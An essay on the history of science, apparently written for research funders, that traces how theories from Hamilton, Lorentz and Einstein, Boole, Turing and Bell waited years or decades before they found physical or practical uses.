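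Schrödinger (1926), in *An Undulatory Theory of the Mechanics of Atoms and Molecules*, explains it geometrically. For a particle with energy *E*, the surfaces on which *W* has a given value travel through space at a speed *u* = *E*/√(2*m*(*E* − *V*)). The particle's possible paths cross these surfaces at right angles, as rays of light cross wave fronts. Schrödinger adds that "nothing of what has hitherto been said is in any way new", and that Hamilton had known it better than many physicists of the 1920s did.

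Schrödinger's new step was to ask why ordinary mechanics fails for atoms. The ray picture of light fails when light meets an obstacle about as small as its wavelength, where only a wave theory works, and mechanics might fail in the same way. To find out, Schrödinger treated *W* as proportional to the phase of a real wave and chose the constant so that the frequency is *E*/*h*, the relation Planck had found. The wavelength is then *u* divided by the frequency, or *h*/*mv*. For a one-gram ball moving at a metre a second, this is less than 10⁻³⁰ metres, so the wave makes no difference. For an electron in an atom, it is about the size of the atom.

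Schrödinger then put the speed *u* into the ordinary equation for waves and got

∇²*ψ* + (8π²*m*/*h*²)(*E* − *V*)*ψ* = 0

where *ψ* is the height of the wave and ∇² adds up its second derivatives in the three directions. For the hydrogen atom, this equation has solutions that stay finite everywhere for any positive energy, which means an electron that is not bound to the nucleus. For a bound electron, whose energy is negative, it has them only at the levels −2π²*me*⁴/*h*²*n*², with *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on (*e* is the electron's charge). Niels Bohr had got these levels in 1913 by adding special rules to classical orbits. For the spring, the wave *ψ* = exp(−π√(*mk*) *x*²/*h*) solves the equation if *E* is ½*hν*, the same lowest energy as before. A letter to Arnold Sommerfeld early in 1926 reported both results before they were in print, according to *Schrödinger’s Wave Mechanics* (2026).

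Historians disagree about how much the analogy with light contributed. *Schrödinger and the genesis of wave mechanics* describes it as Schrödinger's bridge between classical and quantum physics. *On Schrödinger's equation, Hertz's mechanics and Van Vleck's determinant* argues instead that the analogy plays no part in the formal argument of Schrödinger's founding paper, and that the real model was Heinrich Hertz's *Mechanics* of 1894. Whichever is right, the founding paper starts from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so Schrödinger still seems to have drawn on Hamilton's form of mechanics. Monash Lens' *One hundred years before quantum mechanics, one scientist glimpsed a link* (2025) notes that Heisenberg had also used Hamilton's mechanics as a guide.

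### Feynman's argument for keeping several versions of a theory

Richard Feynman drew a general lesson from cases like these in his 1965 Nobel lecture. He said that theories with the same predictions are scientifically indistinguishable but not "psychologically identical" for a physicist trying to get beyond what is already known. Each suggests different changes, so people who start from different versions will come up with different hypotheses about what nobody yet understands.

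Feynman's main evidence was his own work. As a student, he had rewritten the classical theory of electricity without fields, using an action that involved the positions of particles at two different times. His version had no momentum variable and no *H*, so he couldn't use the textbook method to turn it into a quantum theory. In Princeton, he asked a visiting physicist, Herbert Jehle, whether anyone had started quantum mechanics from the action. Jehle showed him a paper in which Dirac said that the function carrying a quantum wave forward by a short time *ε* was "analogous" to an exponential of *i* times *ε* times the Lagrangian. Feynman asked what use that was, then tried setting the two equal. He found that they were proportional and derived Schrödinger's equation. Joining many short steps gave him a third version of quantum mechanics, in which every possible path of a particle contributes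 an amount that depends on that path's action.

For some years Feynman had no use for his version of electrodynamics, and he had not solved a single relativistic problem with it when Willis Lamb measured a small gap between two energy levels of hydrogen. Hans Bethe saw that physicists could calculate the gap if someone altered the theory at high frequencies to make an infinite correction to the electron's mass finite without violating relativity. It was hard to see how to do this in the Hamiltonian version, because observers moving at different speeds split the electromagnetic field into parts differently, whereas Feynman's version required changing only one function. He told Bethe he would bring the answer the next day, but he needed much longer to learn how to do the calculation. Later he worked out in an evening a more general form of a result that had taken another physicist, Slotnick,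 six months.

Feynman was less sure of the lesson than those who quote him tend to be. Most of the ideas he developed dropped out of the final theory, including the action he had started from, and he called the path method useful but "not absolutely necessary". He thought that guessing equations might be a better way to find new laws. He said that someone who learns a subject from an unusual point of view will most likely get nothing from it, because the truth may lie in the fashionable direction. He argued for doing it anyway, partly because a field needs variety and partly because, he claimed, an equivalent view always makes some known problems easier. The second claim is probably too strong, since Symmer's two-fluid theory of electricity was equivalent to Franklin's one-fluid theory as far as anyone could tell, and it made no problems easier.

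### What astronomers got from Hamilton's methods

Hamilton's mechanics was in use long before 1925, which makes it a weaker example for anyone asking a funder to wait ninety years. In the decade after Hamilton's papers, Carl Jacobi turned the Hamilton-Jacobi equation into a way of solving problems, and Butterfield notes that nineteenth-century astronomers used it to calculate motions in the solar system. Vladimir Arnold, whom Butterfield quotes, calls it "the most powerful method known for exact integration" and says that many of Jacobi's problems cannot be solved any other way.

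Jacobi's method works by differentiation. For the spring, the equation for *W* gives

*W* = −*Et* + ∫√(2*mE* − *mkx*²) d*x*

Jacobi proved that the derivative of *W* with respect to *E* stays constant during the motion. Taking that derivative gives *t* − *t*₀ = (1/*ω*) arcsin(*x*√(*k*/2*E*)), which rearranges to *x* = √(2*E*/*k*) sin *ω*(*t* − *t*₀). This is the same oscillation as before, and the method is a roundabout way to find it for a spring. But for a body pulled by two fixed centres of gravity, the method gives a solution that is hard to reach by working directly from Newton's equations.

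Hamilton's frame therefore became useful in under ten years if we count calculation, and in about ninety if we count quantum mechanics. A patron who wanted results soon could have funded it for its use in astronomy. But people kept the part that helped with planets and mostly lost the part about waves, which Louis de Broglie had to rediscover. Schrödinger remarked that while Hamilton's theories in mechanics had become very popular, the route from optics that had led to them was "nearly forgotten".

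### Lorentz and Einstein in 1905

Unlike Hamilton and Newton, Lorentz and Einstein disagreed about what the world contains. Most physicists in 1900 thought light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, and expected the Earth's motion through it to have detectable effects. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves in perpendicular directions, and found no sign of the expected difference in travel time.

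Lorentz kept the ether and kept Newton's space and time. He supposed that a body moving through the ether at speed *v* shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, this takes about 6 centimetres off the planet's diameter. His calculations used new variables for a moving system:

*x*′ = *γ*(*x* − *vt*), *t*′ = *γ*(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), with *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

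For Lorentz, *t*′ was a "local time" that helped with the mathematics, and real time was still *t*.

Einstein began with two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and all these observers measure the same speed for light. The equations for *x*′ and *t*′ follow from these principles, and *t*′ is the time a moving clock shows. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) explains that Einstein started from what Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had derived from the theory of electricity. Poincaré came very close to Einstein's theory. Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel that Poincaré seems to have understood both principles, yet still thought in 1909 that some force squeezes moving bodies. Nielsen guesses that knowing too much held him back.

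Lorentz's and Einstein's theories use the same equations, so experiments of the day could not distinguish them. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) says that they agree on every conceivable experiment, but this is true only of Lorentz's theory in its finished form. His 1904 version, unlike Einstein's theory, implied a recoil in a charged condenser, far too small for the apparatus of the time to detect. Lorentz reached full agreement by adopting Einstein's relations between energy, mass and momentum, but he believed for the rest of his life in a true state of rest that nobody could detect.

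Philosophers worry that if two theories fit every possible observation, no evidence could justify choosing between them. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin answered in 1991 that no claim of equivalence is final. A theory's predictions depend on the other theories used with it, and what people can observe depends on their instruments, so equivalence can end when those theories or instruments change. They added that a theory can gain support from facts it does not imply, through its links to other successful theories. *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, a thesis that uses Lorentz and Einstein as its test case, judges this answer essentially correct but not a complete solution. Even an incomplete answer is useful to a funder, because two theories that are equivalent today may not stay so once people extend them, and research funding pays for that work.

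### Kaufmann's electrons

Experiments could test Lorentz's and Einstein's theories together against other theories, and the first results appeared to contradict both. Walter Kaufmann sent fast electrons from radium through electric and magnetic fields and used the bending of their paths to calculate how their mass grows with speed. Both theories implied that the mass that resists sideways bending grows by the factor *γ*, so at 0.8 of the speed of light it should be 1.67 times that of a slow electron. In Max Abraham's rival theory, the electron is a rigid sphere that does not contract, and the figure at that speed is 1.47. In 1905 and 1906 Kaufmann reported that his measurements were incompatible with what he called the Lorentz-Einstein assumption.

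Lorentz was ready to give up his theory. Einstein admitted in 1907 that Abraham's theory fitted the data better, but thought it unlikely to be right because its assumptions about the electron had no support from a wider theory. Max Planck had meanwhile reanalysed the data and doubted that they could decide between the theories. Alfred Bucherer's measurements of 1908 supported Lorentz and Einstein, as did better measurements in the following decade. A funder who dropped whichever theory failed the latest test would have stopped supporting relativity in 1906.

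Paul Ehrenfest suggested in 1907 that Einstein's electron could be deduced from Lorentz's theory, which would make relativity a restatement of that theory. According to *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012), Einstein replied that the principle of relativity was "merely a heuristic principle" rather than a system. He meant that the principle restricts the form of any law of physics, including laws nobody had found yet.

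### Minkowski, Riemann and a new theory of gravity

The first result was the equivalence of mass and energy, which Einstein found later in 1905. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, takes it as the sign that Einstein's version was more fruitful than Lorentz's. But Lorentz could adopt the relation once Einstein had found it, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, and gravity is a better test.

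In 1908 Hermann Minkowski restated Einstein's theory as geometry. Suppose one observer sees two flashes 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart. A second observer, moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, is present at both flashes and measures 4 seconds and no distance between them. Both observers get 16 when they subtract the square of the distance from the square of the time (5² − 3² and 4² − 0²). Minkowski took this shared quantity to be the real separation between two events in a single four-dimensional spacetime. His version made no new predictions either, and Einstein at first thought it needlessly scholarly.

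Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity because it acts instantly across any distance. If the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at once, and in relativity a signal that is instant for one observer runs backwards in time for another. Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel that this conflict forced Einstein to look for a new theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein noticed that a person falling freely feels no weight, so gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity must bend Minkowski's spacetime, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for the mathematics to describe this.

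Bernhard Riemann had supplied most of it in a lecture in 1854. On a flat sheet, the distance d*s* between two nearby points obeys Pythagoras: d*s*² = d*x*² + d*y*². Riemann allowed a more general rule,

d*s*² = *g*₁₁ d*x*² + 2*g*₁₂ d*x* d*y* + *g*₂₂ d*y*²

in which the numbers *g* can change from place to place, and he extended it to any number of dimensions. Someone who knows the *g*s can tell that a surface is curved without ever leaving it. On a globe, for example, a triangle made of the equator and two lines of longitude 90° apart has angles that add up to 270°. In Einstein's theory, general relativity, matter and energy determine the *g*s of spacetime, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path available.

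Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. It explained why the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows, a discrepancy that astronomers had once tried to explain by proposing an extra planet. The new theory combined special relativity, then ten years old, with Riemann's geometry. Mathematicians had been developing that geometry for its own sake, but it took sixty-one years to find a physical theory that used it. Minkowski's restatement of special relativity could easily have passed for a change of notation, but within seven years it had become indispensable to Einstein's work.

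### The muon test

Around 1940, physicists tested the slowing of moving clocks using muons, particles like heavy electrons that decay after an average of 2.2 microseconds. Cosmic rays produce muons when they hit the upper atmosphere. In 2.2 microseconds, light travels about 660 metres. If moving muons decayed at the same rate as muons at rest, about one in eight billion of those created 15 kilometres up and travelling at 0.995 of the speed of light would reach the ground.

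At that speed *γ* is 10, so the muons should live ten times as long by our clocks and travel about 6.6 kilometres on average, and about one in ten should arrive. This estimate is rough because real muons start with a range of speeds and lose some energy in the air. In 1941 Bruno Rossi and David Hall published measurements of muons at two altitudes in Colorado, and the faster ones did survive longer, by about the amount relativity predicts.

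The test ruled out Newton's absolute time, but not Lorentz's finished theory, in which every process slows down in a body that moves through the ether. Nielsen thinks that Lorentz, had he lived, would have patched his theory again, and that the result would still have been "a massive setback". Muons decay through a force that nobody knew about in 1905, so Lorentz would have had to assume that this force also obeys the rule he had found in electricity. Janssen, in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, identifies the same weakness in the original theory. Lorentz had proved that the laws of electric and magnetic fields keep their form under his equations, but he had to assume that the laws of matter do too. Einstein's theory requires this of every law, because the rule belongs to space and time, whereas in Lorentz's theory each new force that obeys the rule is another coincidence. Most physicists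 had chosen Einstein's theory long before 1941, so the muon result cannot explain their choice.

### Zahar's explanation

Zahar, who had defended the early Copernicans with Lakatos, took up the question in 1973. He thought that Lorentz's theory was respectable and still making progress in 1905, and that Einstein's programme won because it gave better guidance on what to do next. One guideline was to look only for laws that keep their form under Lorentz's equations and reduce to the old laws at low speeds. Another was a rule about symmetry, which *The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles* (2019) quotes: "All observationally revealed symmetries signify fundamental symmetries at the ontological level."

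Einstein's 1905 paper opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. A current flows when the magnet moves towards the coil, and the same current flows when the coil moves towards the magnet. The ether theory treated these as two different processes, with an electric field around the magnet in the first case and none in the second. Under Zahar's rule, a physicist should replace any theory that treats the two cases differently, and Einstein did. On this account, Einstein's programme was more promising than Lorentz's from the start, but it explained more facts only once general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit.

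One objection is that Lorentz's side had the same filter, since Poincaré also required every law to keep its form under Lorentz's equations. Zahar himself later credited him with this. Poincaré even used the requirement to write a law of gravity that acts at the speed of light, ten years before general relativity. If both programmes had the same guidance, it cannot explain why one of them won. *Poincare and Special Relativity* (2011) answers that Einstein and Poincaré had different motives for the same mathematical requirement, and so it pointed them in different directions. For Einstein, laws take the same form for all observers because no observer is special. Someone who believes that can hardly avoid asking why it should apply only to observers in uniform motion, and that question leads to acceleration and then to gravity. Poincaré had less reason to ask it because he still gave priority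 to one frame.

This reply is persuasive but hard to check, since nobody can rerun physics without Einstein to see how far Poincaré's followers get. Aguilar Sandoval (2022), in *Scientific Measurement and the Case of Einstein vs Lorentz*, offers another explanation, attributing part of Einstein's success to his use of the speed of light, whose measured value was stable. Still, a patron in 1907 could have learned something by asking both camps which laws they thought would need rewriting. Einstein was already working on gravity and acceleration that year.

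## Theories that waited for a use: Boole's algebra, Turing's machine and Bell's theorem

Astronomers were using Hamilton's mechanics within ten years, but engineers found no use for George Boole's algebra of logic for about eighty. Alan Turing's definition of computation (1936) and John Bell's theorem about quantum mechanics (1964) also had practical uses only later. To be useful, Turing's definition needed a fast machine and Bell's theorem needed an experiment. Boole's algebra, towards the end of those eighty years, needed only a reader who knew both logic and telephone engineering. All three theories did give their authors a result immediately, though. Engineers would probably also have had relay algebra without Boole and computers without Turing.

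### Boole's algebra of logic

Boole was a self-taught English mathematician who became a professor in Cork. He wanted to find the laws of "those operations of the mind by which reasoning is performed", as he put it in a description of his 1854 book that *Publication of the Laws of Thought* quotes. He wrote *x* for a class of things, such as sheep, and *xy* for the things that belong to both *x* and *y*. Picking out the sheep from among the sheep just gives the sheep again, so

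*x*² = *x*

The only ordinary numbers that obey this law are 0 and 1. Boole used 0 for the class with nothing in it and 1 for the class of everything, so 1 − *x* is everything that is not a sheep. The law gives *x*(1 − *x*) = *x* − *x*² = 0, which means nothing is both a sheep and not a sheep.

Boole's algebra turns arguments into calculations. If *x* stands for sheep, *y* for mammals and *z* for animals, "all sheep are mammals" is *x* = *xy*, because picking out the mammals among the sheep leaves all the sheep. "All mammals are animals" is *y* = *yz*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = *x*(*yz*) = (*xy*)*z* = *xz*, which means "all sheep are animals".

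Traditional logic catalogued valid arguments in a few simple forms, while Boole offered a general procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole* describes how he wrote any number of premises as equations, removed the unwanted terms by fixed algebraic steps, and translated the result back into words. He tried this on Samuel Clarke's and Baruch Spinoza's arguments about an eternal being, and concluded that nobody could prove the existence of an infinite being by pure reason. But he admitted that logicians could reach the conclusions of ordinary syllogisms "with greater facility" without symbols. Boole's algebra was thus already useful in 1854, but mainly for long, tangled arguments that few people needed to solve.

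Engineers later used a modified version of Boole's algebra. Boole allowed *x* + *y* only when the two classes had no members in common. In 1863 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons wrote to him proposing that + should mean "either or both", which makes *x* + *x* = *x*. Boole refused because he wanted to keep the rules of ordinary algebra. Under those rules, subtracting *x* from both sides leaves *x* = 0, so every class would be empty. Jevons published his own version in 1864, and modern Boolean algebra descends from it.

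### Shannon's relay circuits

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. By the 1930s, automatic telephone exchanges contained many relays, in circuits that carried out rules such as "connect the call if this line is free and that one is not". Claude Shannon had learned symbolic logic in a philosophy course at the University of Michigan before becoming a graduate engineering student at MIT. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938), he showed that relay circuits obey the same algebra as statements that are either true or false.

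Suppose a lamp should light when contacts *a* and *b* are both closed, or when *a* and *c* are. In today's convention 1 stands for a closed contact and 0 for an open one. Two contacts in series are *ab*, since current needs both of them closed, and two contacts in parallel are *a* + *b*. The obvious circuit has one branch with *a* and *b* and another with a second *a* contact and *c*, which makes four contacts. By the algebra,

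*ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*)

The right-hand side describes a single *a* contact followed by *b* and *c* in parallel, which does the same job with three contacts instead of four. Both circuits conduct exactly when *a* is closed and at least one of *b* and *c* is closed. Shannon's paper used the opposite convention, with 0 for a closed circuit and + for a series connection, but the equation and the saving are the same.

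School algebra is enough for that example. Other savings depend on the law that Boole had rejected. If a circuit has a branch with only *a* in it next to a branch with *a* and *b*, the second branch is useless:

*a* + *ab* = *a*(1 + *b*) = *a*

This works because 1 + *b* is always 1, even when *b* is 1. Shannon said that 1 + 1 = 1 is the only one of his basic rules that differs from ordinary algebra, and that it makes great simplifications possible. In Boole's system, 1 + 1 had no meaning as a class.

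Shannon reduced one example circuit from 13 contacts to 6. Another circuit had to operate when exactly one, three or four of four relays operated. The simplest version using only series and parallel connections needed 20 contacts. Shannon reduced this to 15 and then 14 with his own methods for other kinds of connection. He also designed an electric combination lock and a circuit that adds binary numbers.

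Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the Engineer's Mind-Set to Boolean*, found that after Shannon's paper, engineers could at first use Boole's algebra in only a few situations, and had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became more generally useful once they had standard types of circuit to apply it to. The 84 years between *The Laws of Thought* and Shannon's paper are therefore, if anything, an underestimate of how long the algebra took to become widely useful to engineers.

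### Relay algebra without Boole

Akira Nakashima, an engineer at the Nippon Electric Company (NEC) in Tokyo, found the same algebra without reading any logic. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, relay design then depended on inspiration, and colleagues saw the designers as temperamental artists. Nakashima collected circuits that earlier engineers had built and looked for common patterns. He treated each contact as having an impedance of either zero or infinity, wrote *A* + *B* for a series connection and *A* × *B* for a parallel one, and worked out the rules. He realised only several years later that this was Boolean algebra.

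Nakashima also preceded Shannon. Yamada (2004), in *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan*, reports that Nakashima began publishing on relay circuits in 1934 and gave a talk in September 1935 that included De Morgan's theorem, a standard result of logic. IEEJ's *Mr. Akira Nakashima and Switching Theory* notes that he and his colleague Masao Hanzawa published the algebraic method in 1936, two years before Shannon. In the Soviet Union, Victor Shestakov proposed a theory of switches in 1935, this one based on Boolean logic, but according to OpenMind he did not publish it until 1941.

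So the practical result would almost certainly have come without Boole, and at about the same time. Boole's algebra did save Shannon some work. Once he had shown that circuits and propositions obey the same rules, he could apply every theorem about propositions to circuits. He copied several from books on logic, while Nakashima had to find his own.

Shannon applied Boole's algebra to switching circuits some eighty years after Boole developed it, but Charles Sanders Peirce, one of the leading logicians of the nineteenth century, had already seen the connection in 1886. History of Information's *Charles Sanders Pierce Recognizes that Logical Operations Could be Carried Out* recounts that Peirce wrote to a former student, Allan Marquand, that electrical switches could carry out logical operations. Marquand drew up a circuit for a logic machine, but there is no evidence that either man built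 one. Peirce understood both the logic and the switches but still got no use from the connection, probably because nobody yet had a switching circuit complicated enough to need an algebra. Telephone exchanges later created that need, and only then was the algebra missing nothing but a reader who could apply it.

### Turing's definition of computation

Turing started from a question in logic posed by David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical procedure to determine whether any given formula of a standard logical system has a proof. A positive answer required only one working procedure, but to show that none exists, Turing had to rule out every possible procedure, and for that he needed a definition of "mechanical procedure". He heard about the problem in 1935 in lectures by the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman. Newman described a constructive process as one that a machine can carry out,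 and Turing then asked what sort of machine that would be.

Turing's answer is a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table specifies, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, this machine adds one to a binary number, starting at the last digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the tape to 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve).

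The table is a finite list, so anyone can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing described a *universal machine* that reads another machine's table and data from its tape and imitates that machine step by step. One fixed machine can therefore do anything that any Turing machine can.

The definition also makes it possible to prove that no machine can do certain tasks. The usual textbook proof starts by supposing that some machine H can always tell whether a given machine, started on its own description, will eventually stop. We could then build a machine D that runs H on whatever description it is given, then runs for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". Started on its own description, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. Turing proved that, similarly, no machine can always tell whether a given machine ever prints a given symbol.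 He then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula that has a proof if and only if the machine prints the symbol. A procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted could therefore be used to tell whether any machine prints the symbol, which no machine can do.

Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion at Princeton a few months earlier by a different method. Turing's frame served his own purpose immediately, since one paper contains both the definition and the answer to Hilbert's question.

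### Did the first computers come from Turing's paper?

The universal machine looks a lot like a modern computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Early machines did not work this way. Operators of ENIAC, an American electronic computer that first ran in 1945, changed its program by moving cables and setting switches, which could take three weeks.

Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, trace the modern computer's design to Turing's 1936 paper. They cite Newman's recollection that Turing was interested in building a universal machine "right from the start". If so, he lacked the hardware, because he thought relays would not be adequate. In 1944 he saw the electronic equipment that the engineer Thomas Flowers had built for breaking codes at Bletchley Park, including Colossus, with about 1,600 vacuum tubes. The next year he designed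 an electronic computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, whose head of mathematics had read the 1936 paper. Newman set up a computing laboratory in Manchester, where on 21 June 1948, twelve years after Turing's paper, a machine called Baby ran the first program stored in electronic memory.

The dispute is mostly about the United States. In 1945 John von Neumann wrote a report on a planned machine called EDVAC, and most early designers followed it. Von Neumann knew Turing's work. His chief engineer at Princeton, Julian Bigelow, told Copeland that von Neumann gave the engineers Turing's 1936 paper to read, and in another interview called Turing's machine "the germinal idea". But Haigh (2014) flatly rejects the claim that Turing invented the computer.

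Historians later found a typescript of lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945. In it he clearly explained the universal machine, which he called "simple and neat", and warned that the comparison with real computers breaks down because nobody can wait for ever for an answer. Yet the EDVAC report never mentions Turing's machine. If von Neumann could explain the idea so well and still left it out of his design, it probably didn't help him much. Edgar Daylight replies that a yes or no on influence is too simple, since people cannot write down everything they know. His point is fair, but it makes the claim of influence very hard to test.

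*Less is more in the Fifties* (2017) complains that people often merge the EDVAC design, the universal machine and the stored-program computer into one idea. Separating them makes it easier to ask what would have happened without Turing:

- Automatic computers would have come anyway. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania started building them without knowing about Turing's paper. Konrad Zuse had a general-purpose relay computer working in Berlin in 1941, and said he first heard of the paper in 1948.
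- Stored programs would probably have come too. Copeland and Sommaruga themselves credit the ENIAC engineer Presper Eckert with the idea of storing instructions as numbers, which he had in 1944. Eckert had invented a memory in which pulses circulate through a tube of mercury, and it could hold instructions as easily as data. Zuse sketched a stored program in a notebook in 1938.
- The proof that a single machine is enough for every mechanical procedure is harder to replace. Copeland and Sommaruga find no evidence that Zuse had this concept. A 1946 design paper by von Neumann and two colleagues does appeal to "formal-logical" work showing that stored instructions can direct any sequence of operations.

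Turing's frame seems to have given early computer designers some confidence, and a few of them a reason to start, but not a design to follow. In *Agent foundations*, an essay on alignment theory, Altair describes Turing as studying computation so that people could build better computers. That description fits Newman's memory of Turing better than it fits Turing's 1936 paper. From the late 1950s, theorists made the paper's definition a foundation of computer science and used it much as Turing had, to prove what computers can and cannot do.

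### Bell's inequality

Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, worked on particle physics and accelerators at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and thought about the foundations of quantum mechanics on the side. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Einstein and two colleagues had argued in 1935 that the theory must be incomplete, and that particles carry further properties, which physicists call hidden variables, that settle the results in advance. David Bohm had constructed a hidden-variable theory in 1952, but in it a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle far away. Bell wanted to know whether a better theory could avoid that.

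Most physicists thought the question of hidden variables was philosophical, because they presumed a hidden-variable theory would make the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In 1964 Bell proved, without any new data, that no hidden-variable theory without instant influences can match all of those predictions. Experiments could therefore distinguish such theories from quantum mechanics, though they could not distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's.

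John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the most widely used version in 1969, now known by their initials as the CHSH inequality. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, in distant laboratories. Alice measures one of two properties, and her result is always +1 or −1. Call the results *A* and *A*′. Bob does the same, with results *B* and *B*′. Suppose that each pair of particles carries all four answers from the start and that Alice's choice of measurement cannot affect Bob's answer. Then for every pair,

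*AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′)

Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the reverse is true. So the whole expression is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, *S*, must lie between −2 and 2. Alice and Bob can each measure only one property per pair, but if they choose which one at random, they can estimate each of the four averages from a different set of pairs.

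Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. For pairs of photons in a suitable entangled state, the average product of the results is cos 2*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between Alice's polariser and Bob's. If Alice uses 0° and 45° and Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°, their angles differ by 22.5° in three of the four combinations, each of which gives cos 45°, or about 0.707. In the fourth, the angles differ by 67.5°, which gives −0.707. This term is subtracted, so it also adds 0.707, and the total is 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.83.

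### Experiments from 1972 to 2015

Bell's theorem lacked a test. His original argument assumed perfect correlations, which no real apparatus produces, so a test also required the 1969 version. Stuart Freedman and Clauser did the first experiment at Berkeley in 1972, using a calcium source of photon pairs that colleagues there had already developed. In about 200 hours of measurements, their results exceeded the limit for theories without instant influences by about six standard deviations.

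The polarisers had stayed in fixed positions long enough that some unknown signal could have passed between them. In Paris in 1982, Alain Aspect and colleagues changed the measurement settings about every 10 nanoseconds, while light needed 40 nanoseconds to get from one side to the other, and the results still exceeded the limit. In a separate experiment the same year, with polarisers that registered both possible results, they found *S* = 2.697 ± 0.015. But the switching followed a regular pattern, and the detectors caught only a small fraction of the photons, so the experimenters had to assume that the photons they missed were like the ones they caught.

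In 2015 a team in Delft removed both weaknesses in a single experiment, using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They got a result from every one of their 245 trials and found *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20. With so few trials, a theory without instant influences would produce a value at least that high by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Within months, teams in Vienna and Boulder reported much stronger statistics using photons. No experiment can completely rule out the possibility that something in the past fixed both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices.

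### From Bell's theorem to secret keys

Artur Ekert, then a graduate student at Oxford, found a practical use for the inequality in 1991. To exchange secret messages, two people, Alice and Bob, need a random key that only they know. In a version of Ekert's protocol with photons, they receive entangled pairs, choose their polariser angles at random and then publicly announce the angles, but not the results. When the angles match, their results agree and become the key. They calculate *S* from results at other angles. If an eavesdropper has measured the photons on the way and sent on replacements, each replacement has a definite polarisation, so *S* cannot exceed 2. If *S* is near 2.83, Alice and Bob know that nobody has intercepted the key.

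Quantum cryptography in general did not need Bell's theorem. In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published a protocol that produces a key using single photons and relies on the fact that measuring a photon generally disturbs it. In 1992, with David Mermin, they showed that entangled pairs can also produce a secure key without a Bell test.

The inequality became essential for a stricter kind of security, in which users do not have to trust their own equipment. A dishonest supplier could sell Alice and Bob devices that ignore the photons and read out a prewritten list of answers, of which the supplier keeps a copy. Such devices can pass the checks in the 1984 protocol but not a Bell test, because the derivation of the limit of 2 covers every possible list. Dominic Mayers and Andrew Yao proposed certifying untrusted devices in this way in 1998, and in 2007 Antonio Acín and colleagues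 calculated how much secret key a given value of *S* guarantees against a broad class of attacks. Users still have to prevent leaks from their laboratories and choose their settings at random.

This method, called device-independent key distribution, needs a high *S* and almost no lost particles, so it became feasible only with the technology behind the 2015 experiments. In 2022 a team at Oxford used two strontium ions about two metres apart. They obtained a key of 95,628 bits from 1.5 million entangled pairs collected over nearly eight hours, with *S* at about 2.68. A team in Munich separated two rubidium atoms by 400 metres and got *S* of about 2.58, but did not collect enough data for a key. Neither system was practical for commercial use, but these demonstrations came 58 years after Bell's paper and would have been impossible without an inequality like his.

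Someone else might have found Bell's inequality. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky pointed out in 1994 that Boole had worked out general conditions of this type in 1862, while studying which sets of probabilities are mutually consistent. The mathematics was available for a century, but nobody had a reason to apply it to particles until Bell asked whether a hidden-variable theory could avoid instant influences.

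### Who could have supplied the missing complement

A funder of logic in 1937 could have done little to bring Turing's theory into use sooner. Fast electronic switching came from engineers with large budgets and urgent problems in telephony, radar and codebreaking, and the new computer memories grew out of radar work. Preserving the theory in the meantime cost almost nothing, because the paper was in print and Turing had other work.

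The delay after Bell's theorem was easier to shorten. Experimenters could learn from the theorem what to measure, and much of the apparatus existed within a few years. The main obstacle was that most physicists regarded the subject as a distraction, and a modest grant in 1965 might have brought the first test forward. It would have done much less to speed up device-independent cryptography, which also needed decades of progress with trapped atoms and detectors.

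Boole could not have asked a funder for the reader his algebra needed, because automatic telephone exchanges did not exist in his lifetime. Turing and Bell could at least have described what their work lacked. By the 1930s, Boole's algebra needed an engineer who had taken a philosophy course. That would have cost less than what Turing's or Bell's work needed, but nobody could have known to pay for it. Funders can encourage such meetings between fields by supporting broad education and clear textbooks, but they cannot predict which meeting will matter.

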